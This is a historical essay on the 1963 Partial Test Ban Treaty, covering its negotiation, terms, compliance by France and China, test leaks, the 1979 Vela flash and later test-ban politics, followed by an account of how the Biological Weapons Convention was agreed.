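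On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He had rejected a version of this ban from Eisenhower in 1959, the same proposal from Kennedy and Macmillan in 1961, and their full draft of August 1962. Goodby and his colleague Thomas Pickering had written most of that draft, which became the basis of the treaty.

Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, led the American delegation, and Lord Hailsham, a cabinet minister, led the British one. At their first meeting, on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. Harriman assured him that the United States did not intend to spy. As Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat the mice but not the bacon lying in the room. When Harriman suggested leaving someone in the room to watch the cat,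 Khrushchev replied that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

Neither side pressed the point. A ban that left out underground tests needed no inspectors, because each government could detect the forbidden explosions from outside the other's territory. The Americans had a further sign that Khrushchev had made up his mind. Carl Kaysen, a member of their delegation, recalled that nobody answered when they telephoned the Soviet geophysicists they knew, who were the experts on underground tests.

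The remaining arguments were about politics. Khrushchev wanted a non-aggression pact between the two military alliances, and Harriman and Hailsham put him off by saying they had to consult their allies. The Soviets dropped a reference to France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960 but was not taking part in the talks. The Americans dropped an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to use to dig canals. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July.

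### What the treaty forbids

The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* reproduces the treaty's five articles in full. Article I obliges each party to prohibit, prevent and not carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, at any place under its jurisdiction or control. Because the ban covers "any other" nuclear explosion, a government cannot evade it by calling a weapon test an engineering project.

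The clause on debris crossing borders covers explosions in any other environment, which in practice means underground. It sets no minimum amount, so read literally it bans any underground test that sends even a trace of debris across a border. Article I also forbids parties to encourage or take part in banned explosions anywhere, so a signatory may not help a non-signatory to test in the atmosphere.

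Under Article II, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, so each of the three can veto any amendment. Article III lets any country join the treaty.

Article IV gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's "subject matter" have endangered its most vital interests. The wording took several days to settle. The Americans needed a withdrawal clause to satisfy the Senate and wanted it to mention nuclear explosions, with Chinese tests in mind. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused, perhaps because this would have looked as if Washington were pressing Moscow to do something about China. The agreed phrase, "subject matter", meant nearly the same without mentioning explosions.

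The treaty has no article on inspection and sets up no agency to watch for violations. Each party monitors its rivals' compliance without their help, which is called unilateral monitoring.

### The Joint Chiefs, Teller and the Senate

Kennedy could not count on the military to support a test ban treaty. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could keep the United States superior in nuclear weapons. If they testified against a treaty, the Senate would probably reject it.

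Once the text was final, the Chiefs reviewed it afresh. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, they wrote that they had deliberately set aside the positions they had taken before. They believed that the Soviets were ahead in very powerful bombs, and they worried that "euphoria in the world" would weaken Western vigilance. But they expected the treaty to widen the split between Moscow and Beijing and to make international politics more stable. They supported it on four conditions:

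- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- continued funding for the weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric testing
- better monitoring of foreign nuclear activity

Kaysen called this a "high price". To meet the third condition, the government kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff on standby until 1993, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion.

Edward Teller, whose defence of testing had made him Pauling's chief opponent, campaigned against the treaty. In 1958 he had asked negotiators to leave room for underground tests. The treaty allowed them, but he still wanted freedom to test in the atmosphere, especially to develop missile defences. The Federation of American Scientists (1963), whose members included people who had worked on nuclear weapons, strongly endorsed the treaty. On 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

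### Why the three governments agreed

Fallout best explains the form of the treaty, which bans the kinds of test that contaminated other countries and, under the debris clause, permits underground tests only if their debris stays within the testing country's borders. Khrushchev told Harriman that a test ban would only satisfy public opinion that the contamination would stop, though he added that this would be a "big thing indeed". Fallout explains the timing less well. People had been alarmed about it since 1954, but both governments still carried out huge tests in 1961 and 1962, and a Gallup poll in July 1961 found Americans in favour of testing by two to one. An atmospheric ban would also have prevented more fallout in 1959, when Khrushchev rejected it as "deceptive to the world", than in 1963.

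The missile crisis seems to explain the timing better. It had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and their letters afterwards led to the talks in Moscow. But they first tried for a comprehensive ban, and five months after the crisis they still disagreed about the number of inspections. Khrushchev then withdrew his offer of inspections while relations were improving. The easing of tension made both men want an agreement, but it did not determine which agreement they could reach.

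Kennedy wanted the treaty mainly because he feared that more countries would get nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and China worried him most. One of his officials raised the idea of arranging with Moscow an "accidental" bombing of Chinese nuclear sites, according to Unredacted's *the possibility of an accidental drop on chinese nuclear facilities* (2014). Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act jointly with the United States against the Chinese programme. When Harriman asked about China, Khrushchev looked around the table as if searching for it and suggested that Harriman go to Beijing, if he could get a visa.

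The treaty was a weak means of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and Kennedy's advisers knew it. It could not bind a country that didn't join, and a new nuclear power could still test underground. In February 1963, the US disarmament agency doubted that even a comprehensive ban would significantly hinder the spread, although it thought such a ban would make other measures easier. Some advisers simply believed the partial ban "was worth a try".

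The treaty could be useful to Khrushchev even if China ignored it. On 18 July Harriman cabled a theory, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the only country refusing to cooperate on a "highly emotional subject". Chinese and Soviet delegations were quarrelling in Moscow that same month, and Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would be a way to call China to account when it tested. Unlike the other motives, the wish to isolate China explains why Khrushchev reversed himself in the summer of 1963. But Harriman was guessing at Soviet motives, and Khrushchev never confirmed the theory to him.

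Moscow had a similar worry about West Germany. The Soviets disliked an American plan to share a nuclear fleet with European allies because they saw it as a step towards a German bomb. A West German signature on the treaty would make such a bomb harder to develop. But the treaty did not restrict the shared fleet, and Soviet negotiators in Moscow showed little interest when Harriman raised the spread of nuclear weapons.

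Sceptics can point out that the two governments gave up little. In January 1959 John McCone, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission and wanted to go on testing, proposed banning only atmospheric tests because his underground programme could then continue. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, advised Kennedy that under such a ban the United States could keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Khrushchev said at the Moscow talks that countries had already done enough tests and could go on building weapons. He was probably giving up less than he would have in 1961, when a Soviet diplomat complained that his country had conducted 70 tests and the Americans more than a hundred. The Soviet test series of 1961 and 1962 had narrowed that gap.

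Generals and senators consented to the treaty because it required them to give up little, but that does not explain why anyone wanted it. Giving up atmospheric tests was still a real sacrifice. For seven months after September 1961, the United States tested only underground, then resumed atmospheric tests because its experts feared that the Soviets could otherwise take the overall lead within two or three years. Kennedy's promise at American University not to test in the atmosphere applied only as long as other states refrained, and the Joint Chiefs insisted on being ready to resume.

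This matters in the example of the hundred countries, where a pact among the few states able to test failed because each would have given up a benefit of 10 to avoid much less harm. If underground tests let each of three testing states keep 8 of the 10, each gives up only 2 to avoid harm of 3, so the pact is worth joining. A state would still not stop alone, because it would give up 2 to avoid harm of only 1. The American record fits this middle case better than the sceptical one, in which a state gives up less than 1 and would have stopped without a treaty.

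## Compliance and refusal after 1963: France, China, leaking tests and the 1979 flash

The three countries that negotiated the treaty have not tested in the atmosphere since, but after August 1963 they carried out more than twice as many tests underground as they ever had in the open air. The table uses the counts in *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*, from the website Atomic Archive, with the atmospheric tests split into those before and after the treaty was signed. The atmospheric columns include a few tests under water and in space.

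| Country | Atmospheric, before the treaty | Atmospheric, after it | Underground, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 0 | 815 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 496 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 0 | 24 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 160 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Other tallies differ a little. IARC counts over 1,850 underground tests instead of 1,528, mainly because the Soviet Union often set off several bombs at once and some tallies count each one. Underground bombs were also smaller. Their combined yield was about 90 megatons, according to *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, compared with 440 megatons for atmospheric tests.

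Radioactivity in the air fell quickly. The superpowers had finished their last atmospheric series in late 1962, and the debris still in the stratosphere came down over the next few years. By 1967 strontium-90 was settling on the northern hemisphere at less than a tenth of the 1963 rate. Carbon-14 fell more slowly. The tests had nearly doubled the amount in northern air, and by the mid-1970s plants and oceans had absorbed more than half of the excess.

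The explosions had stopped before anyone signed the treaty, so its contribution was to prevent another round. The previous pause had lasted less than three years and ended in the largest series of tests ever held. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success but say it also furthered the arms race by making underground tests routine. The public lost interest once the visible harm was gone, and Kimball and Boese think this weakened the pressure for a complete ban, which took another 33 years to negotiate. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty* (2016), credits the treaty with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests cost new nuclear powers much more.

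### France and China stay outside

President Charles de Gaulle refused to sign because the treaty left the superpowers' arsenals untouched while making it harder for France to build its own. Kennedy hinted at technical help that would make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle was not interested. The Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and proposed a conference on abolishing nuclear weapons. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

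The example of the hundred countries helps explain why France and China refused to join. The treaty's three founding members may have given up only 2 of their 10 units of benefit, because they could keep testing underground. France and China had not yet built a hydrogen bomb and had little or no experience of underground testing, so they would have given up much closer to the full 10.

France had begun testing in the Algerian desert. After Algeria became independent, France moved its testing to Mururoa and Fangataufa, two atolls in French Polynesia, and held atmospheric tests there from 1966 to 1974. China tested at Lop Nor, in its far west, and held the world's last confirmed atmospheric test there on 16 October 1980.

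France and China carried out 69 atmospheric tests after the ban. *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* puts France's atmospheric tests at 10 megatons and China's at about 22. Together that is an eighth of what the superpowers exploded in 1961 and 1962 alone, so the two holdouts reduced the benefit of the ban without cancelling it. Neither superpower used the treaty's three-month exit clause to resume atmospheric testing. Both were far ahead and could keep improving their weapons by testing underground, so they had little to gain by leaving.

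As usual with fallout, many of the people exposed had no say in the tests. In July 1974 the cloud from a French test didn't rise as high as planned and drifted over Tahiti, the most populous island in French Polynesia. In October 1976 rain over Pennsylvania brought down fresh iodine-131 from a Chinese test, and the iodine reached the milk of local cows.

### Australia and New Zealand take France to court

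On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each brought a case against France at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. France had never signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so the two countries could not accuse it of breaking the treaty and needed another rule that applied to France.

Australia argued that fallout violated its sovereignty because France was depositing radioactive material on Australian soil without Australia's consent. On this view, a country had the right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation, whether or not the dose was large enough to make anyone ill. Australia also claimed that the tests interfered with ships and aircraft on the high seas, and that every state had a right to be free of atmospheric tests by anyone. New Zealand went further on this last point, asserting a right that belonged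 to the whole international community.

France answered, outside the courtroom, that the fallout was too slight to endanger anyone and that without proven damage it had broken no law. The dispute repeated the quarrel between Pauling and Teller in legal terms. A state that must prove damage can almost never win a case about fallout, because nobody can trace a particular cancer to a test. But if lack of consent is enough, even a harmless trace of fallout breaks the law, and smoke from a neighbour's power station might too. Australia's position was also a little awkward, since it had allowed Britain to test nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1950s.

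France denied that the Court had any authority over its national defence and refused to appear. In June 1973 the judges voted eight to six for an interim order requiring France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries. France ignored the order and tested that summer and the next.

Meanwhile the French president's office announced in June that the 1974 tests would be the last in the atmosphere. The new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, repeated this to journalists in July. The foreign minister told the UN General Assembly the same in September, and the defence minister confirmed it.

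On 20 December 1974 the Court ruled by nine votes to six that these statements legally bound France. A state that publicly makes a promise, and means to be held to it, takes on an obligation even if nobody offers anything in return or formally accepts it. The two countries had wanted the tests to end, and France now had to end them, so the Court said there was nothing left to decide and never ruled on whether it is unlawful to spread fallout over a country without its consent.

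Four of the dissenting judges objected jointly that Australia had asked for a declaration that the tests were illegal, which is different from a promise to stop. Their objection seems right. The majority got a binding obligation from a government that had refused to send a lawyer, but it set no rule for later cases in which one country's activity endangers others. When France resumed underground tests in the Pacific in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

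### Why the two holdouts stopped

The court case was one of several pressures on France. Trade unions in Australia and New Zealand boycotted French ships and goods. In 1973 New Zealand sent a frigate towards Mururoa with a cabinet minister aboard. Protesters sailed small boats into the test zone the same year, and French sailors boarded one and beat its skipper.

None of this cut a series short. When France announced in June 1974 that it would move its tests underground, it gave as its reason "the stage reached in carrying out the French nuclear defence programme". It had tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1968 and was now ready to drill shafts into the atolls. It held nearly 150 more tests underground and did not stop until January 1996. China's record is similar. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and first tested underground in 1969. It tested both in the atmosphere and underground during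 the 1970s, and only underground after 1980, until its last announced test in July 1996. Its premier, Zhao Ziyang, did not promise until 1986 that China would hold no more atmospheric tests. Nobody took China to court, and there is little evidence of what its leaders thought about fallout.

So technical progress explains when the two countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, but not why they wanted to. Underground tests are expensive, and very large ones are hard to contain, so weapon designers had little technical reason to prefer them. France tested underground in Algeria 13 times between 1961 and 1966, yet chose atmospheric testing when it moved to the Pacific. It went back underground after its Pacific neighbours had made atmospheric tests embarrassing, which they could do partly because the treaty had made such tests look like something respectable states no longer did.

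Later nuclear powers give better evidence about this influence, because they could have tested in the atmosphere from the start. India and Pakistan had signed the treaty and tested only underground. North Korea never signed it and has defied almost every other nuclear rule, yet all six of its tests between 2006 and 2017 were also underground. In 2017 its foreign minister suggested that it might explode a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, but it has not done so. The treaty may not be the reason, because underground tests also hide a bomb's design from foreign air samplers and spare China, North Korea's only important ally, the fallout.

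### Leaks that both sides tolerated

Some underground tests still leaked radioactive debris. According to the United Nations, an underground test produces negligible fallout when fully contained, but one that "vents" through cracks to the surface can release a great deal of debris. A leak broke the treaty only if the debris crossed a national border.

The first serious case came on 15 January 1965, when the Soviet Union exploded a 140-kiloton bomb at shallow depth in Kazakhstan to dig a reservoir, and the debris drifted as far as Japan. The United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet ambassador replied that the explosion had taken place deep underground and that the leak was too small to matter abroad. The United States did not press the point. It had its own plans for nuclear excavation, and scientists abroad later detected debris from Schooner, an American cratering test of December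 1968.

The worst American leak was an accident on 18 December 1970, when a 10-kiloton test in Nevada called Baneberry opened a fissure in the ground and a radioactive cloud rose some 3 kilometres. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended testing for about six months and tightened its rules. Later tests leaked far less. In 1989 analysts working for the US Congress calculated that a person standing at the edge of the site, at the worst spot for every leak since Baneberry, would have received a total of 32 extra minutes' worth of natural background radiation.

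The two governments could also disagree in good faith about what counted as a breach. The English text forbids underground explosions that cause debris "to be present" beyond the border. The equally authoritative Russian text refers to radioactive fallout settling there, which may not cover a few atoms caught in a filter at high altitude.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty through leaks, and the Soviet government complained about American ones. Neither threatened to withdraw. A strict reading of the treaty would have endangered the underground programmes that both militaries had insisted on keeping, and the leaks delivered a tiny fraction of the dose from the tests of 1962. Monitoring had worked, since each side usually knew about the other's leaks. But the treaty gave no third party the power to decide how much debris was too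 much, and the two rivals preferred to leave the question open.

### The flash of 22 September 1979

A more serious breach may have gone unpunished too. Just before 1 a.m. GMT on 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, launched to watch for nuclear tests, recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean.

A nuclear explosion in the air produces two flashes. The fireball shines brightly for an instant, then the shock wave heats the surrounding air until it becomes opaque and hides the light. As the shock wave expands and cools, the air clears and the fireball shines through again, for longer. Very few natural events produce this pattern. Vela satellites had recorded it 41 times before, and each time other evidence had confirmed a test. The new signal suggested a bomb of about 2 or 3 kilotons.

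Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, which were cooperating militarily at the time. Both had joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so an atmospheric test by either would have violated it. South Africa was building nuclear weapons but later disclosed that it had no usable device until November 1979, so if there was a test, the bomb was probably Israeli.

The Carter administration asked a panel of scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study the evidence. In 1980 the panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two light sensors gave readings of the second peak's brightness that differed in a way not seen in known tests. A source close to the satellite could have caused this, for example sunlight glinting off fragments that a tiny meteoroid had knocked loose from the satellite. American aircraft had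 searched for radioactive debris and found none.

Other government scientists disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sound signals that it thought came from an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, which belong to South Africa. The radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico had picked up an unusual ripple in the upper atmosphere that night. Laboratory tests also found iodine-131 in the thyroids of Australian sheep slaughtered that autumn. Iodine-131 decays so fast that it must have been produced recently. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that wind and rain could have carried the iodine from the suspected site, and that the sound signals were also evidence of a nuclear test.

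Each item has a possible innocent explanation, but dismissing them all requires several coincidences, so a test seems more likely than not. In February 1980 President Carter wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb at sea. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* refers to strong evidence of a test, probably by Israel with South African cooperation. It leaves the event out of its count because no government or international body has officially called it a nuclear explosion.

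Carter had reasons not to settle the matter. A finding against Israel would have triggered a 1977 American law on cutting off aid to countries that newly exploded nuclear devices, only months after he had brokered peace between Israel and Egypt. He was also asking the Senate to approve SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union that depended on American satellites to catch cheating. His case would have been weaker if he had admitted that somebody had tested a bomb and that the United States could not prove who. The sensors did disagree, so it would go too far to say that politics dictated the Ruina panel's answer, but the White House had no incentive to reduce the uncertainty.

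The 1979 episode shows that unilateral monitoring has a political weakness. The government that owns the satellite also decides how to interpret the signal, and it may have other interests at stake in its relations with the suspected country.

### The comprehensive ban and the threat to resume testing

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, after France and China had finished their last test series. It bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground, and provides for the on-site inspections that Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on. It has 188 signatories, and in July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, 2026).

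The treaty is nevertheless not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology and nine of those ratifications are missing. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Requiring all 44 ratifications prevents a holdout from gaining an advantage over countries already bound, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

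An international network of sensors already operates, but inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) takes effect, so small underground explosions are still hard to verify. In 2026 the United States accused China of holding a secret test at Lop Nor in June 2020, and China called the accusation "entirely unfounded". The available seismic data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

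The United States alleges that China muffled the explosion by "decoupling" it, which means setting it off in a large cavern, a method Albert Latter described in 1959. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (2026), the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect such tests. The experiment also used radioactive tracers, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

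By then the informal halt to testing was already in doubt. In late October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that he gave the order to the Pentagon, which tests missiles, while the Department of Energy is responsible for warheads, and that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clear up the confusion. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

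Russia says it will keep its moratorium on nuclear testing unless another country breaks its own. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated this in mid-November 2026 and denied that Russia and China had tested in secret, according to the Russian state media report *Ulyanov* (Kashevarova, 2026). At the United Nations in August, the disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had warned that "even contemplating such a course is dangerous", according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

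On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). A senior State Department official has still not ruled out a full-scale underground test, which would be the first American one since 1992 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). The United States has more to lose than its rivals if countries generally resume testing. It has held 1,030 tests and China only 45, and experts expected other countries to use the chance to catch up (quoted in Losey, *Experts*, 2025).

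All of this concerns underground tests. No government appears to have proposed resuming atmospheric tests, either since October 2025 or in the years just before; only commentators have raised the idea. In May 2024 Dmitry Suslov, a Russian foreign-policy analyst, suggested a "demonstrative" nuclear explosion, with the mushroom cloud shown live on television around the world, to frighten Western governments out of arming Ukraine. The Russian government did not take up the suggestion.

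## How the Biological Weapons Convention was agreed without inspections

The Partial Test Ban Treaty could work without inspectors because a nuclear explosion in the open air is easy to detect from abroad. A laboratory growing anthrax is hard to detect, but the governments that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention still left out inspections, largely because the United States had already decided that it did not want biological weapons.

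### A ban on use in 1925

In the First World War, German agents infected livestock bound for the Allies with anthrax. This made little difference to the war, whereas poison gas killed and injured soldiers on a huge scale. At a conference in Geneva in 1925, France proposed outlawing the use of gas, and Poland suggested adding bacteriological weapons, as Rissanen recounts in *The Biological Weapons Convention*. The conference adopted both ideas in the Geneva Protocol of 17 June. Most governments then considered germs fairly useless compared with gas, according to Lele's *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), so they gave up little by accepting the addition.

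The Protocol did not restrict making or storing the weapons. Some states also declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy, or an enemy's ally, broke it. For these states it was only a promise not to use the weapons first, and they could justify a stockpile as a means of retaliation. During the Second World War at least seven countries worked on biological weapons, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the Protocol, used them against China. The United States had not ratified it either.

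### A weapon that poorer countries could afford

The American programme ran from 1943 to 1969 and had its main laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. By the late 1960s the army had stocks of the agents that cause anthrax, tularemia, brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis, as well as fungi for destroying crops.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, visited Fort Detrick in 1963 while working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He described the visit in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. His guide showed him a building about seven storeys high, with fake windows, where the army could grow anthrax spores in a 10,000-gallon vessel. Meselson asked why, and the guide replied that spores would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

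Meselson thought this was a reason to stop. The United States was one of the few countries that could afford nuclear weapons, so it gained from keeping mass destruction expensive. If American scientists showed that a cheap weapon worked, they would be doing other countries' research for them. He compared this research to making hydrogen bombs for a dollar apiece.

His papers had little effect until a series of embarrassments, mostly over chemical weapons, drew attention to the subject. In 1968 nerve agent from an army test in Utah drifted off the range and killed thousands of sheep. Television networks investigated, and critics of the Vietnam War were already attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides there. On 30 April 1969 Meselson testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The same day Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of the chemical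 and biological programmes because he expected more criticism. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) reproduces Laird's memorandum.

Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was in charge of the review. He had been Meselson's friend and neighbour at Harvard. The two had run into each other at Boston airport after Nixon's election, and Kissinger had asked Meselson, "What should I do about your thing?" Meselson sent him papers and gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, which Kissinger passed on to Nixon.

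### What the review concluded

In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, summarised the review in ten pages. They accepted that a small amount of a biological weapon could infect hundreds of square miles, but objected that nobody could reliably predict the effects of an attack or confine them to the target.

Biological weapons were also slow to retaliate with. The United States might not notice a germ attack at once, and its own germs would then need time to make anyone ill. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably have made biological weapons redundant. Agents that merely incapacitated people seemed useful only for a first strike on an unprepared enemy that could not escalate. Biological stocks also decayed, so the army had to keep replacing them. A year's supply of wheat rust, a crop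 disease, came to 16 tons and cost $800,000.

In the same review, officials judged chemical weapons much more favorably. Nerve agents act quickly, which makes them usable on a battlefield. Some officials also argued that if the Soviet army used gas in Europe, American retaliation with gas would force Soviet soldiers to fight in masks and protective clothing too. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents and kept most of its options for retaliating with them.

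The staff set out four choices for biological weapons: a full arsenal, an arsenal of incapacitating agents only, research for both attack and defence, or research for defence alone. Laird's department and nearly every other agency chose defensive research, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not. The Chiefs believed the Soviet Union was working on biological weapons, and they wanted to be able to retaliate in kind without resorting to nuclear weapons. At the council's meeting on 18 November, their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, argued for keeping the programme but did not persist once he saw that he was alone.

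Laird's other reason for giving up biological weapons was to protect the chemical programme. He complained that people who opposed biological warfare also turned against chemical warfare, and he told officials to stop using the abbreviation "CBW", which lumped the two together.

Scientists outside the government were making similar arguments. Joseph Slater, the president of the Salk Institute, a biology research centre in California, wrote to Kissinger about a meeting of 29 experts that July. Slater (1969) reported that the group thought biological agents added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. One participant, the former UN ambassador James Wiggins, suggested that the United States renounce the weapons unilaterally and reserve the right to answer a biological attack by other means. In October Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, endorsed a similar recommendation from the president's scientific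 advisory committee and urged Nixon to publicise it widely.

Meselson's argument and the staff's are compatible only if a weapon's usefulness depends on what else its owner has. Otherwise, if germs were too unreliable to be worth having, the United States had little reason to fear that others would copy them. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gains almost nothing from anthrax, but a country with none might gain a crude way to threaten cities. The American programme was also not a technical failure. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes it as having finally reached fruition, after 25 years of effort, just when Nixon ended it.

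### Nixon renounces germs, then toxins

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He also renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals. Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the formal order, recorded the president's support for a British proposal for an international ban and his decision to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. By then 69 countries had ratified the Protocol, including every major industrial power except the United States and Japan.

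Nixon had told his advisers that the public relations aspect was "very important". The next day he had Kissinger point out to White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved this. Meselson rang Kissinger on the evening of the announcement to congratulate him. According to the record of the call, Kissinger said they had worked quietly, which made it hard for anyone to mobilise opposition.

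The announcement did not mention toxins, which are poisons made by living things, such as the botulinum toxin that bacteria produce. Toxins cannot multiply or pass from one victim to another, and chemists can synthesise some of them. The army had 23,000 cartridges loaded with botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin. The incapacitating toxin was the only one the Joint Chiefs considered worth developing further.

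By Meselson's account, the Joint Chiefs nevertheless wanted to keep toxins of every origin, and the State Department wanted to renounce them all. Laird wanted to keep only those made by chemists, and Kissinger recommended the same compromise to Nixon. Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing for complete renunciation. It covered technical matters, such as the weight of artillery shells, and had a section on the president's credibility. There Meselson quoted the *Washington Post*, which had asked in an editorial how Nixon could "renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism". In February 1970, in Florida, Nixon chose to renounce all toxins. Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on credibility was the only part that had mattered to the president.

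### From the British draft to a joint text

Britain put forward its draft convention on 10 July 1969, at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Earlier proposals had treated chemical and biological weapons together. Because armies had used gas on a large scale and were reluctant to give it up, Britain dealt with biological weapons first and promised to continue negotiating about chemical weapons.

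The British draft had no routine inspections, but it provided for investigations. A country that believed an enemy had attacked it with germs could complain to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. Complaints about secret production would go directly to the Security Council. Countries that joined the treaty would also have to help any country that came under biological attack.

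James Leonard, who headed the American delegation, recalled that most delegations received the proposal coldly. The Soviet Union objected that the Geneva Protocol and UN resolutions had always treated chemical and biological weapons together, and warned that a separate ban on biological weapons might intensify the chemical arms race. That worry was reasonable, because Laird wanted to separate the two partly to save the chemical programme. Many neutral countries also wanted a single treaty.

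Nixon's renunciation made the British approach more respectable, but the talks in 1970 produced nothing. On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff wrote to Kissinger the same day, in *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, that on first reading the Soviet text looked very similar to the British one.

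The Soviet draft left out two provisions of the earlier British draft. One banned the use of biological weapons, which the Soviets considered the Geneva Protocol to have settled. The other provided for investigations by the Secretary-General, and without it every complaint would go to the Security Council. The United States accepted both omissions. The Convention's members later made up for part of what had been lost without changing the text. They declared in 1991 that a country could also request an investigation through the Secretary-General, and in 1996 that using biological weapons would violate the Convention.

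The Soviet government did not explain its change of mind convincingly. Suresh (2025), in *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention*, attributes it to diplomatic strategy and believes that Moscow did not intend to comply. The Soviet Union did later expand its biological weapons programme in secret, but this does not prove that its leaders had already decided to do so in March 1971. A simpler explanation is that the United States was already giving up its biological weapons without getting anything in return. The Soviet Union could therefore no longer hope to trade a ban on biological weapons for a ban on chemical weapons, and it had little to lose from a treaty without inspections, whether or not it meant to comply.

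The two superpowers then submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971. Twelve delegations, including Britain's, submitted the final version on 28 September, according to *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of Bacteriological Weapons* (1971). The international lawyer Tuzmukhamedov records that the UN General Assembly approved it on 16 December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention.

Governments began signing the Convention in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972. To take effect, it needed 22 ratifications, including those of the three host governments. The US Senate took until December 1974 to approve it, because senators first wanted to settle whether the Geneva Protocol covered the tear gas and herbicides used in Vietnam. The Convention entered into force on 26 March 1975. Its members had promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, but did not complete a treaty on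 them until 1993.

### A ban defined by purpose

Article I bans members from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents in war. It does not list forbidden germs.

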